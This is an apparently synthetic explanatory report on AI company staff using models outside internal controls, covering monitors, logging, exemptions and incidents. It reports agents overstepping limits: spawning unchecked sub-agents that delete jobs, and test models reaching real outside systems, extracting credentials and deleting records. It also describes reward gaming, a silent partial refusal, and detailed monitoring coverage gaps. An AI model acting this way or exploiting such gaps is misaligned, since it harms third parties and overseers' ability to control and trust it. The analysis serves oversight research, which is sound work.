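# AI company staff using models outside their employer's own controls

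## How AI companies use their own models, and which controls apply

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build AI models and sell access to them. Their staff also use these models, usually before any customer does and sometimes in versions never released to customers. The companies control this use through refusals trained into the model, filters, permission checks, logging, and automated review of the logs. Some staff use falls outside one or more of these controls. This can happen because a researcher has an exemption, a setting is wrong, an old configuration is still in place after a policy change, or someone deliberately avoids a control.

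*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a model available for use only inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes deployment from development by counting a system as deployed once it performs tasks and produces value for the company. The distinction is blurry in practice because a company can keep training and modifying a system while its staff use it.

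### What staff use the models for

Coding is the most familiar use. Kwon and Casper cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generates roughly 90% of the company's code. Much of this work goes to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools, for example to run code. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use of the model Claude Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other agent work across research, model training, security and the safeguards on public products. Some of that work ran without frequent human interaction. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic conceded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the company's risk analysis.

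Staff also use models to evaluate and run other models. Anthropic used Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers while training and testing Mythos Preview. Kwon and Casper describe systems that decide which other systems to call on, and internal research systems that can launch training runs. A single instruction from an engineer may therefore start several models, including some the engineer never prompts directly.

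Stix and colleagues give an economic reason for companies to use their newest models internally. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, and a company that automates part of their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. Keeping its best model hidden from competitors also helps. They expected that some systems would only ever be used internally. The following year brought an example, when SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) that Model 2 was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that quotes the company's August risk report at length, thezvi writes that Model 2 is for internal use only. thezvi finds it plausible either that the model is specialised for internal tasks or that Anthropic thinks it too dangerous to release.

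### One request, from prompt to action

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes how Anthropic screened customers' prompts to its public model, Fable 5, before the model responded. Classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block prohibited content, checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. When they flagged a prompt, the customer received either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic also kept prompts and outputs for 30 days.

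Suppose an engineer inside an AI company asks an agent to find out why a training job keeps crashing and to fix the code. The first controls that apply are the guardrails, meaning the refusal training, blocking classifiers and permission checks that limit what a model will do. Refusal training is part of the model, while a classifier is separate and checks the model's inputs or outputs. Neither should react to this harmless request, and either may be missing in an internal version of the model.

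The agent works through the problem in text, known as its chain of thought, and proposes an action, such as changing a line in a configuration file. Before the change is made, a permission check may ask the engineer to approve it. A real-time monitor, which can stop an action before it takes effect, may also review it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a monitor for test environments. When its classifier detects an attempt to escape the environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's reasoning as well as its actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI likens this system to its internal monitoring. In April 2026, Anthropic relied on either blocking classifiers or a sandbox for its most autonomous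 internal agents. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that limits what an action can reach.

If nothing stops the action, it runs, and the system logs it, keeping a record of prompts, outputs and actions that someone can examine later. A log doesn't prevent anything by itself, but if the agent deletes a colleague's files, the log helps staff work out what happened and perhaps repair the damage. A logged action is not necessarily reviewed. In the August report, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic excluded some non-coding use from automated review but still logged most of that traffic.

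Offline monitoring is the automated review of logged use after it happens. At Anthropic, a model reads what the agents wrote and did and flags suspicious steps. Another stage filters out common false alarms, and researchers read the most worrying cases. The monitors look for agents that seriously depart from what the user wanted, deceive the user, sabotage the task, damage the company's security, or try to make a model harder to observe. When staff find such a case, they can reverse the action, search for similar cases, and change the safeguards.

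The engineer's repaired code then has to pass a review before it enters the shared codebase. In April, Anthropic described human reviewers working alongside a model that checks for security flaws and for changes whose effect doesn't match their stated purpose. Research code went through this automated check less consistently. Thezvi inferred that by August humans no longer did most of the reviewing. A stricter rule protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A second employee has to approve a request for access to them.

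A control's timing determines which harms it can limit. Offline monitoring, which happens after the fact, works for damage that the company can undo, but Anthropic calls it unsuitable for irreversible actions. "Outside the controls" can also describe very different situations. A researcher may use a model that refuses nothing while a monitor reads a log of the whole session. Another employee may use an ordinary, well-guarded model in a session that leaves no record. If something goes wrong in the unrecorded session, the offline monitor has nothing to read and an investigator has little evidence, even though that arrangement looks safer.

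### Why use inside the company differs

According to Kwon and Casper, companies accept weaker safeguards internally because they control the environment and the users are employees. This explanation is reasonable up to a point, but it depends heavily on staff being reliable, and several differences between internal and public use make mistakes more serious internally.

Staff may be using an unfinished model. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, often from the middle of training and never released, and it can behave differently from the eventual product. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive caveats to its answers. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Testing also tends to lag behind use. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before internal deployment,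 but thezvi reports that this review was much shorter than one before a public release, and that such reviews draw mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. As a precaution, the company first deployed the model in places with better controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied its model GPT-6 Astra, lists stricter isolation, checkpoint encryption, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

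Staff may also have access to helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with any request. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use them in research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful.

Internal users also have wider permissions. Customers reach a model through a defined interface that limits and records what they do. An employee may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. An internal agent may read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and work close to systems that hold user data or the weights of other models. Google makes the general point in its AI security guidance that the more an agent can do on its own, the worse a failure can be if its actions have no guardrails.

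The evidence on internal use is limited. Kwon and Casper describe what internal use permits and give examples, but they did not survey how often each arrangement occurs. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that outsiders knew very little about internal deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed far more, but they still choose what to make public.

### Why safety research needs unguarded models

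Even a careful company has a reason to use helpful-only models, because testers learn almost nothing about a model's ability when it refuses a task. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether its model Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so only the helpful-only version gave a usable result. It showed that the model fell well short of the capability required.

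Classifiers distort measurement in the same way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same training, but Fable 5 has cybersecurity classifiers that send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed much like Opus 4.8 in the cyber tests, while Mythos 5 without safeguards scored far higher. Anyone who tested only Fable 5 with its classifiers would have badly underestimated the capabilities available to someone who stole the weights. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had this problem with Fable 5 because some of their prompts were refused and others went to the weaker model.

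Researchers also want to know how a model behaves without safeguards. OpenAI gave two models very hard hacking tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. A safeguard that blocked each attempt would have changed the behaviour being studied.

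Some research requires harmful-looking output. Anthropic, for example, had a helpful-only model play a misaligned character to test whether its monitors would catch the resulting transcripts. Ordinary models can be poorly suited to such work. thezvi describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but held back from inventing new ones, and the researchers discovered this only three days later, when they read through the notebook by hand. Whether Claude was wrong to hold back is debatable, and thezvi has some sympathy for it. But a silent partial refusal is worse for researchers than an open one, because they can mistake it for a negative result.

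None of these reasons justifies working unobserved. OpenAI ran its hacking test in a simulated environment with the safeguards in observation-only mode, so they could record what the model did without interfering. Researchers who need a model that doesn't refuse requests rarely need to turn off logging. Testing without safeguards does carry risk. After models under test had reached real outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its production safeguards would have added a layer of defence that those tests lacked.

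### Five ways to end up outside a control

An approved experiment and a theft can leave the same gap in the monitoring record. They differ in whether anyone gave permission, whether the person knew a control was missing, and what the person wanted. The examples below are invented.

- Authorised exemption: permission for named staff or tasks to work without a control. A biologist has written approval to question a helpful-only model for two weeks.
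- Unnoticed gap: a control is missing and nobody involved knows it. A team adopts a new tool, and months pass before anyone realises that its sessions never reached the monitor.
- Workaround for convenience: a workaround is a departure from a required procedure, usually made to get legitimate work done. An engineer with a deadline that evening skips a slow approval step and means to sort it out on Monday.
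- Deliberate evasion for a purpose the person thinks good: the person knows the rule, breaks it and feels justified. A researcher who suspects managers of burying a safety problem uses a model off the record to gather evidence.
- Malicious use: the person intends theft or harm. An employee uses an unguarded model to help steal research for a competitor.

One category can turn into another. An exemption that outlives its project becomes a gap, and a workaround that a whole team copies may come to look like policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a legitimate flag, meant only for internal use, that also switched off blocking and logging for outside contractors and so created a gap that went unnoticed. The categories still need different remedies. Better software can close a gap, and a workaround usually suggests that people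 find a procedure too slow, but neither observation helps much against a thief.

Security specialists would place all five under insider risk, the risk of harm, deliberate or not, from people with legitimate access. Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" by their access, regardless of intent, as people who have or can request entry to systems that process model weights. It said in April 2026 that its security standard did not extend to defending against them.

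### The person and the model

A model can also avoid controls, and much of the writing on internal deployment is about that possibility. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, which evaluates frontier models, lists employees who misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons separately from agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. OpenAI likewise distinguishes malicious users from a model's own unauthorised actions. Anthropic's April risk update covers only harm that the model causes autonomously and expressly excludes intentional misuse. Its phrase "rogue internal deployment" refers to a model that sets up its own operation beyond the company's monitoring, not an employee who does so.

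This report concerns employees, but the controls on them overlap with those on models that act against their users' wishes. Monitors that look for such models are less suited to catching a model that faithfully carries out a malicious user's instructions, although the same logs could expose both. Kwon and Casper note that an employee could turn an internal system towards harmful ends deliberately, or by accident with a badly written prompt. An employee who means no harm but skips the monitor to save time also leaves the agent unwatched. If the agent then exceeds its instructions, the company may learn of it only from the damage.

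## Documented cases of model use outside company controls

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The company's 186-page *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, is the main source and describes several failures of its own controls. Anthropic disclosed others in separate posts that summer. Two older episodes, one involving OpenAI and Microsoft and the other xAI, are documented in less detail and are less closely related to the subject.

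Much more of a record survived in some cases than in others. Anthropic has almost nothing to examine in one case, while in another it had complete transcripts that nobody read for months. This difference affects what anyone can now say about the harm, especially about what the model or the person was trying to do.

### An unlogged employee and the deleted jobs

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging the employee's AI use, and its offline monitoring did not cover it either. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start further agents, which ran without permission checks and were also outside the monitoring. One of them deleted many jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster). The fullest retelling is in a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk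 Report* (2026).

Anthropic staff noticed that jobs had been deleted, which led them to discover the agents and shut them down. An agent that had only copied a file or changed a line in someone's experiment would not have set off an alarm.

Several controls were missing, for at least two separate reasons. Nothing this employee ran was logged or monitored. The permission checks were missing because of the instructions, which would presumably have had the same effect for a fully logged colleague who used them. Either failure alone would have been less serious.

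Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The deletion was probably a mistake, since agents that start many processes often have to clean up after themselves. But an agent that deliberately deleted other people's jobs to free up capacity for its own would have caused the same damage. A reviewer would normally distinguish between the two by reading the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran just before the deletion.

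This case is harder to classify. The old instructions look like an unnoticed gap. The missing logs could be an authorised exemption, if somebody had approved this employee's arrangement, or a second gap, if nobody had. The published accounts don't make clear which it was, and they don't include the date or how long the agents ran. Nothing in them suggests that the employee meant harm, or even knew that the further agents would skip the checks.

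Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the bypass. The monitoring gap took longer to close. According to the August report, as quoted by thezvi, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on the most sensitive clusters. By the end of that month, Anthropic had extended it to most other internal agent use and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. That description fits this case but does not cover an employee who chooses weaker protections on purpose.

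### Eleven months without biological filters

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers blocked nothing on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges were involved. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model, instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

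The internal-use setting described earlier caused the gap by turning off both the blocking of requests and the recording of flags. The gap could last so long because flags weren't recorded. If the filter had still recorded what it would have blocked, reviewers could have noticed that prohibited requests were going through. Instead, their queue was empty, much as it would have been if nobody were misusing the model.

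Of the five situations, this is the clearest example of an unnoticed gap. The contractors used the systems that Anthropic and its vendors gave them. The case is relevant to internal use because Anthropic had created the exemption for its own staff, whom it had hired and vetted, and then mistakenly extended it to people whom outside vendors had vetted. Many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's classification. In a footnote, Anthropic added that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role, in which contractors deliberately try to elicit harmful answers, would have been enough.

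#### The review of old transcripts

Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message from the period for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had potential for both harmless and harmful use.

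Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. That is reasonable, but the review supports it less firmly than the figure of 62 suggests. Anthropic reached that figure by setting aside transcripts according to their origin, which is weak evidence of the writer's intentions. Red-teaming is the obvious cover for a contractor who wants to ask about weapons, as Anthropic's own footnote implies. The arithmetic above leaves 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30. If five of the 378 had been written with malicious intent, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The Next Web mentions no manual reading of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, the group that would include any employee misusing a model.

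Judging transcripts one at a time may also miss misuse spread across many conversations. Anthropic is reassured partly because the conversations were short, and it believes real help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of more than 2,600 each, and a patient person could spread a project over many short conversations. Elsewhere, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because some harmful campaigns consist of requests that look innocent individually and can only be detected across many of them.

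None of this is evidence that anyone misused the models. Few people want to make such weapons, and the practical obstacles are large. The review makes widespread, blatant misuse look very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against misuse by a small number of careful people.

The discovery also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the February 2026 risk from its models in this area from very low to low. The original rating appeared in its first risk report, published that month while the filters were still off, and Anthropic admits that it had not considered the human feedback platforms at all. The Next Web quotes the company's broader inference that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. The concern is reasonable, because a mistake on this scale that lasted for eleven months suggests that the company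 had a poor view of its own settings, whatever the contractors did.

### Contractors who reached an unreleased model

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a small group of contractors, working for data-labelling vendors, who had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models unrelated to their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was then among the company's most capable models and not generally available.

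The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for roughly two of them, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The contractors' requests went through the vendor environment, not the customer interface.

The contractors used their legitimate access to get further access that nobody had given them. The case is quite different from that of the missing filters, though both happened on the same platforms and ended in the same month. Exploiting a flaw to get a credential is hard to do by accident, but the published accounts don't give the contractors' motives. They may have been curious about a famous model, wanted a better tool for their own projects, or planned to sell what they obtained. thezvi notes that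 Anthropic reviewed the logs and thinks a biological threat unlikely. He would worry far more about distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. The case therefore falls somewhere between a workaround and malicious use, with no good basis for choosing either.

The contractors had access for weeks, until someone tipped off Anthropic, which closed the route ninety minutes later. That response was impressively fast, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the company would find such a route by itself.

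### Tests that removed the safeguards on purpose

Companies that test a model's hacking ability without its safeguards rely on a sealed environment to contain what the model does. In the first half of 2026, some of Anthropic's test environments were not sealed, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built them knew this.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models ran without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that accompany public releases, although they had kept their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm, Irregular. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The test machines had no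 connection to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data.

The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

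The incidents were recorded in transcripts but went unnoticed for around three months because nobody had read the transcripts to look for them. Once somebody did, finding them took about a day. There was also time to catch them in progress, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring, a proper check of the internet connections beforehand, or a more thorough reading of transcripts and network logs would have helped. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, offline monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the cyber incidents occurred.

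Testing without classifiers was an authorised exemption, so it broke no rule, and the previous section gave good reasons for it. But the approval assumed that the environment was sealed, and nobody had independently checked this. Whoever approves such a test is approving both the removal of a safeguard and the quality of whatever replaces it, but may have looked closely only at the removal.

#### The fourth incident

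The first review covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic describes these as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while thezvi makes the stronger claim by treating the figure as the number of times a model had open access. Six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents.

That count was incomplete. To publish quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while preparing material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in September. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had occurred in January, about seven months before staff found it.

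Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and agents started by other agents. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

This is much better evidence than the first review. The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful but small check on the method, because a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The search also could not cover anything that left no transcript, which excludes the agents on the sensitive cluster.

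A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US congressman Greg Casar lists questions about the incidents that the company had not fully answered. They include which models, test types and period the 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, which it could not. The question about warnings affects how the case is classified, because the problem could not be called "unnoticed" if someone had raised it and been ignored.

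#### How the account changed

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the models had been doing. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted models from various points in the transcripts, altered the evidence to see whether their behavior changed, and examined their internal activity. The researchers concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

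In July, Anthropic wrote that the model in the most harmful incident had extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. According to the September summary of that incident, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The company revised its July account of the models' behaviour within two months, after several weeks of work with full transcripts and repeated experiments. It still describes some of its evidence about the models' internal state as weak. It has no monitoring record for the agent that deleted the jobs, so its belief that the deletion was an honest mistake may well be correct but deserves less confidence than the July account did.

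The tests resumed once Anthropic had added monitoring and other protections, and it now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A separate incident involved the UK government's AI Security Institute, a partner that Anthropic does not control. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute tested several models with safeguards removed and internet access deliberately granted. Ten of the 122 runs of one challenge led to actions against real targets on the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations before the institute's test, but the halt did not stop the institute from running its authorised test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

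### Older cases at OpenAI and xAI

Two earlier episodes often come up in discussions of weak internal control. In both, people bypassed a company's approval process, which is a different kind of control from logging or classifiers. Neither episode is really about staff using a model for their own work.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It later confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

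The missing control here was a decision, not a piece of software, and the people who acted worked for OpenAI's partner. The public record doesn't establish whether they knew they needed approval and went ahead anyway, which would be a workaround, or whether each company thought the other had dealt with it, which would be an unnoticed gap. No specific harm to users has been established. The case is unusual because it became public through a former employee and a newspaper, about a year and a half after the event and despite an initial denial.

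In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. The company reversed it. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions in the early hours of 14 May and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, add further checks and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

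If Babuschkin's account is right, the February change comes closest among these cases to a person breaking a rule for a purpose they thought good. It could equally have been a matter of convenience, if the employee didn't think the change needed approval. xAI did not name the person behind the May change or give a motive, so that case can't be classified beyond saying that somebody acted deliberately. Both accounts come from the company, which had an obvious interest in blaming an individual rather than a policy. The public noticed both changes first, and fairly quickly, because they affected a product that millions of people could see. The public would not see a similar change to an internal agent's instructions.

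### What case reports can show

Every one of these cases is known because somebody discovered it and somebody then made it public. Both steps filter the evidence.

In the cases where we know how the problem was discovered, the company's routine monitoring was not what first detected it. Jobs vanished from a cluster, an outsider sent a tip, a competitor's announcement prompted a search, and users noticed Grok's strange replies. Staff gathering files for METR found transcripts that the search had missed. The Next Web explains what caused the missing biological filters but not how Anthropic noticed them.

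Monitoring may work more often than this suggests, because incidents that a monitor catches early tend to be small, and companies have less reason to write them up. It is easier, and probably more serious, to underestimate how much misconduct occurs. Cases with visible damage, or with a witness willing to speak, are far more likely to appear in the record than quiet ones. If an unlogged agent does what a dishonest employee asks and breaks nothing, nobody has much reason to investigate. Monitors may also miss some of the misconduct they cover. When Anthropic tested new offline monitors on its cyber incidents, they missed one of the three that it had studied in depth.

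The known durations are misleading in a similar way, because they probably understate how long such gaps last. The gaps of eleven, seven and three months all ended in discovery. Gaps that are still open are missing from the list, and the longest-lasting gaps are the most likely to be missing.

Most of the detailed cases here come from Anthropic, which reflects its willingness to publish more than how its controls compare with those of other companies. Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problems. In August, The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that kept fewer records, or searched them less thoroughly, would have fewer publicly known failures.

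Even Anthropic's account is incomplete. The company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review a draft of part of the report. Claude found the draft mostly candid, but objected that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident Claude considered among the most informative about how the models behave. It argued that the company could have published a more abstract version. Outside readers can't tell whether that incident resembles the ones described here. thezvi was moderately reassured by the report, provided the published failures are a large share of the serious ones, but thinks the same list would be bad news if they are a small share.

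Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out one outside check, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can test whether the company's reasoning is coherent, but it can't discover incidents that the company left out or doesn't know about. METR's later investigation of the cyber incidents has much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

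The cases show that certain failures are possible at a company that was trying to prevent them. An old set of instructions can start agents without permission checks, and a setting for staff can end up applying to 50,000 contractors. The cases can't be used to calculate a rate without knowing how much internal use there was and how carefully somebody had searched it. The cyber evaluations come closest to providing one, with six runs in 141,006, but the next incident turned up in transcripts that the search had missed.

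The cases are also unevenly spread across the five situations, with most involving unnoticed gaps or authorised exemptions. The contractors who obtained the API key, and whoever changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, acted deliberately, but their reasons are unknown. None of the accounts establishes that an employee used a model intending to cause harm.

None of these cases involves a safety researcher who deliberately avoided a company's controls, whether to speed up legitimate work or to gather evidence of wrongdoing, and there is no well-known confirmed case elsewhere. Safety researchers do work with unguarded models, but those in the examples here had permission. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. Such a researcher would know what the company records, would probably be careful not to damage anything, and might have sympathetic colleagues. A company that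 did find out could handle it as a private disciplinary matter and publish nothing about it.

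## What companies report about monitoring their own staff's use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their staff's model use they monitor automatically. OpenAI gives one percentage for one kind of use, while Anthropic gives several sampling rates but only loosely describes the people they apply to. The companies' figures measure different things, and the other large American developers don't appear to have published any.

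A company may record a session, have a monitoring model check the record, and have a person read it. The number of sessions usually falls sharply at each step, so a company that records nearly all sessions may have people read almost none of them. Coverage is the share of all model use that a monitor has access to. Recall is the share of harmful activity within that use that the monitor flags, and it can be poor even when coverage is complete.

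A reported percentage also depends on whether it counts employees or use. Suppose a company monitors the sessions of 92 of its 100 employees, and the other eight each use agents five times as much as each monitored employee does. The company can truthfully report that it monitors 92% of employees, even though its monitoring covers only about 70% of the use.

The published figures mostly describe monitors that look for misbehaving models, so an employee's session can count as covered even though the monitor isn't looking for misuse by the employee. Detecting that misuse is largely the job of other systems. Anthropic's security team watches servers and staff devices for outside attackers and malicious insiders, and separate automated systems look for particular kinds of misuse, such as work on biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the misuse systems "heavily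 but not universally" on internal traffic, but it gave no percentage for them or for the security monitoring.

### Anthropic's figures up to February 2026

Anthropic (2025) gave early figures in a pilot report on the risk that a model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company finalised it in October 2025, but the report mostly describes the monitoring in place that summer.

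Automated monitoring covered "a large majority" of internal use of Claude Code, a coding agent that was staff's most common way of letting a model take consequential actions directly. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model ran on 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It also read the other actions in the same task, so it examined more than 10% of the agent's actions in total. Of roughly 50,000 actions a week, about ten looked suspicious enough to send to a researcher.

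Monitoring was heavier when a model was new. In Claude Opus 4's first week of internal use, an older model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 Claude Code sessions, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. The closer review was sensible because staff know least about a model in its first week. That coverage suggests the later 10% rate was a choice about cost and effort, at least at that scale of use.

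A "fairly small minority" of employees had opted out of the monitoring. Anthropic gave the example of people who used Claude Code with user data, which required privacy protections that the monitor couldn't yet provide. The exemption was authorised and had a respectable purpose, but the unmonitored employees were not a random selection of staff. Some of them handled user data, where an agent's mistake or a dishonest employee could do more damage than in an ordinary codebase. Anthropic described employees as opting out, rather than individual sessions, so the exemption may also have covered their routine coding.

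Claude Code was the only agent these figures covered. Many of Anthropic's research teams were trying out new agent designs, and the company thought many of these experimental agents had wider permissions and less monitoring than the standard tools.

Anthropic's coverage figures had barely changed by February 2026. It again reported a supervising model for more than 90% of employees, now running on "at least" 10% of code edits and commands. It gave the same explanation for the opt-outs but described the later steps more fully. The supervisor produced about 10,000 flags a week, another model removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags.

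Meanwhile, according to the same Anthropic report, staff were increasingly running coding agents autonomously, using software that lets developers build their own agents. If the monitoring did not cover this use, the monitored share of all agent use would have fallen even while the monitored share of Claude Code use stayed the same. The February figures are about Claude Code, so they don't show whether that happened.

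### The pipeline in April 2026

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described its monitoring much more fully and included internal traffic beyond Claude Code. The monitoring has two stages. In the first, two monitors, both using Claude Opus 4.6, check samples of exchanges between staff and models. One reads only the model's response, including its extended thinking, which is the reasoning it writes out before acting. The other also reads the prompt, which for an agent contains the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps.

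The sampling rates depend on the kind of traffic. Anthropic treats the most common agent scaffolds separately. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking, from the most common scaffolds | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
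| Exchanges in which an agent acts, from the most common scaffolds | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and response | A further 0.02% |

Anything that the response-only monitor flags also goes to the monitor that reads prompts.

Sampling 25% of exchanges can reveal more than 25% of the work, because an agent's task usually involves many actions and each new prompt includes the earlier part of the task. Anthropic therefore estimated that the monitor covered most prompts from the common scaffolds.

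The lowest rates are one exchange in 500 and one in 5,000. The company samples ordinary conversation, in which the model uses no tools, least often. That makes sense for a monitor meant to catch agents doing damage, since a model without tools can't delete anything. But an employee who wants dangerous information may use only conversation, and the company would then depend on its separate misuse systems, for which it has published no rate.

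The second stage filters and summarises the flags, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week. A trajectory is the record of everything an agent did on a task. The amount people review has grown with each report, from about ten actions a week in 2025 to 20 transcripts in February and 50 trajectories in April, though the units differ and internal use was also growing.

Use that is described as monitored has therefore rarely been looked at by a person. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the pipeline didn't alert a researcher to either case. These deletions are separate from the one by the unlogged employee's agent, where the monitor had nothing to flag.

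#### Who and what fell outside it

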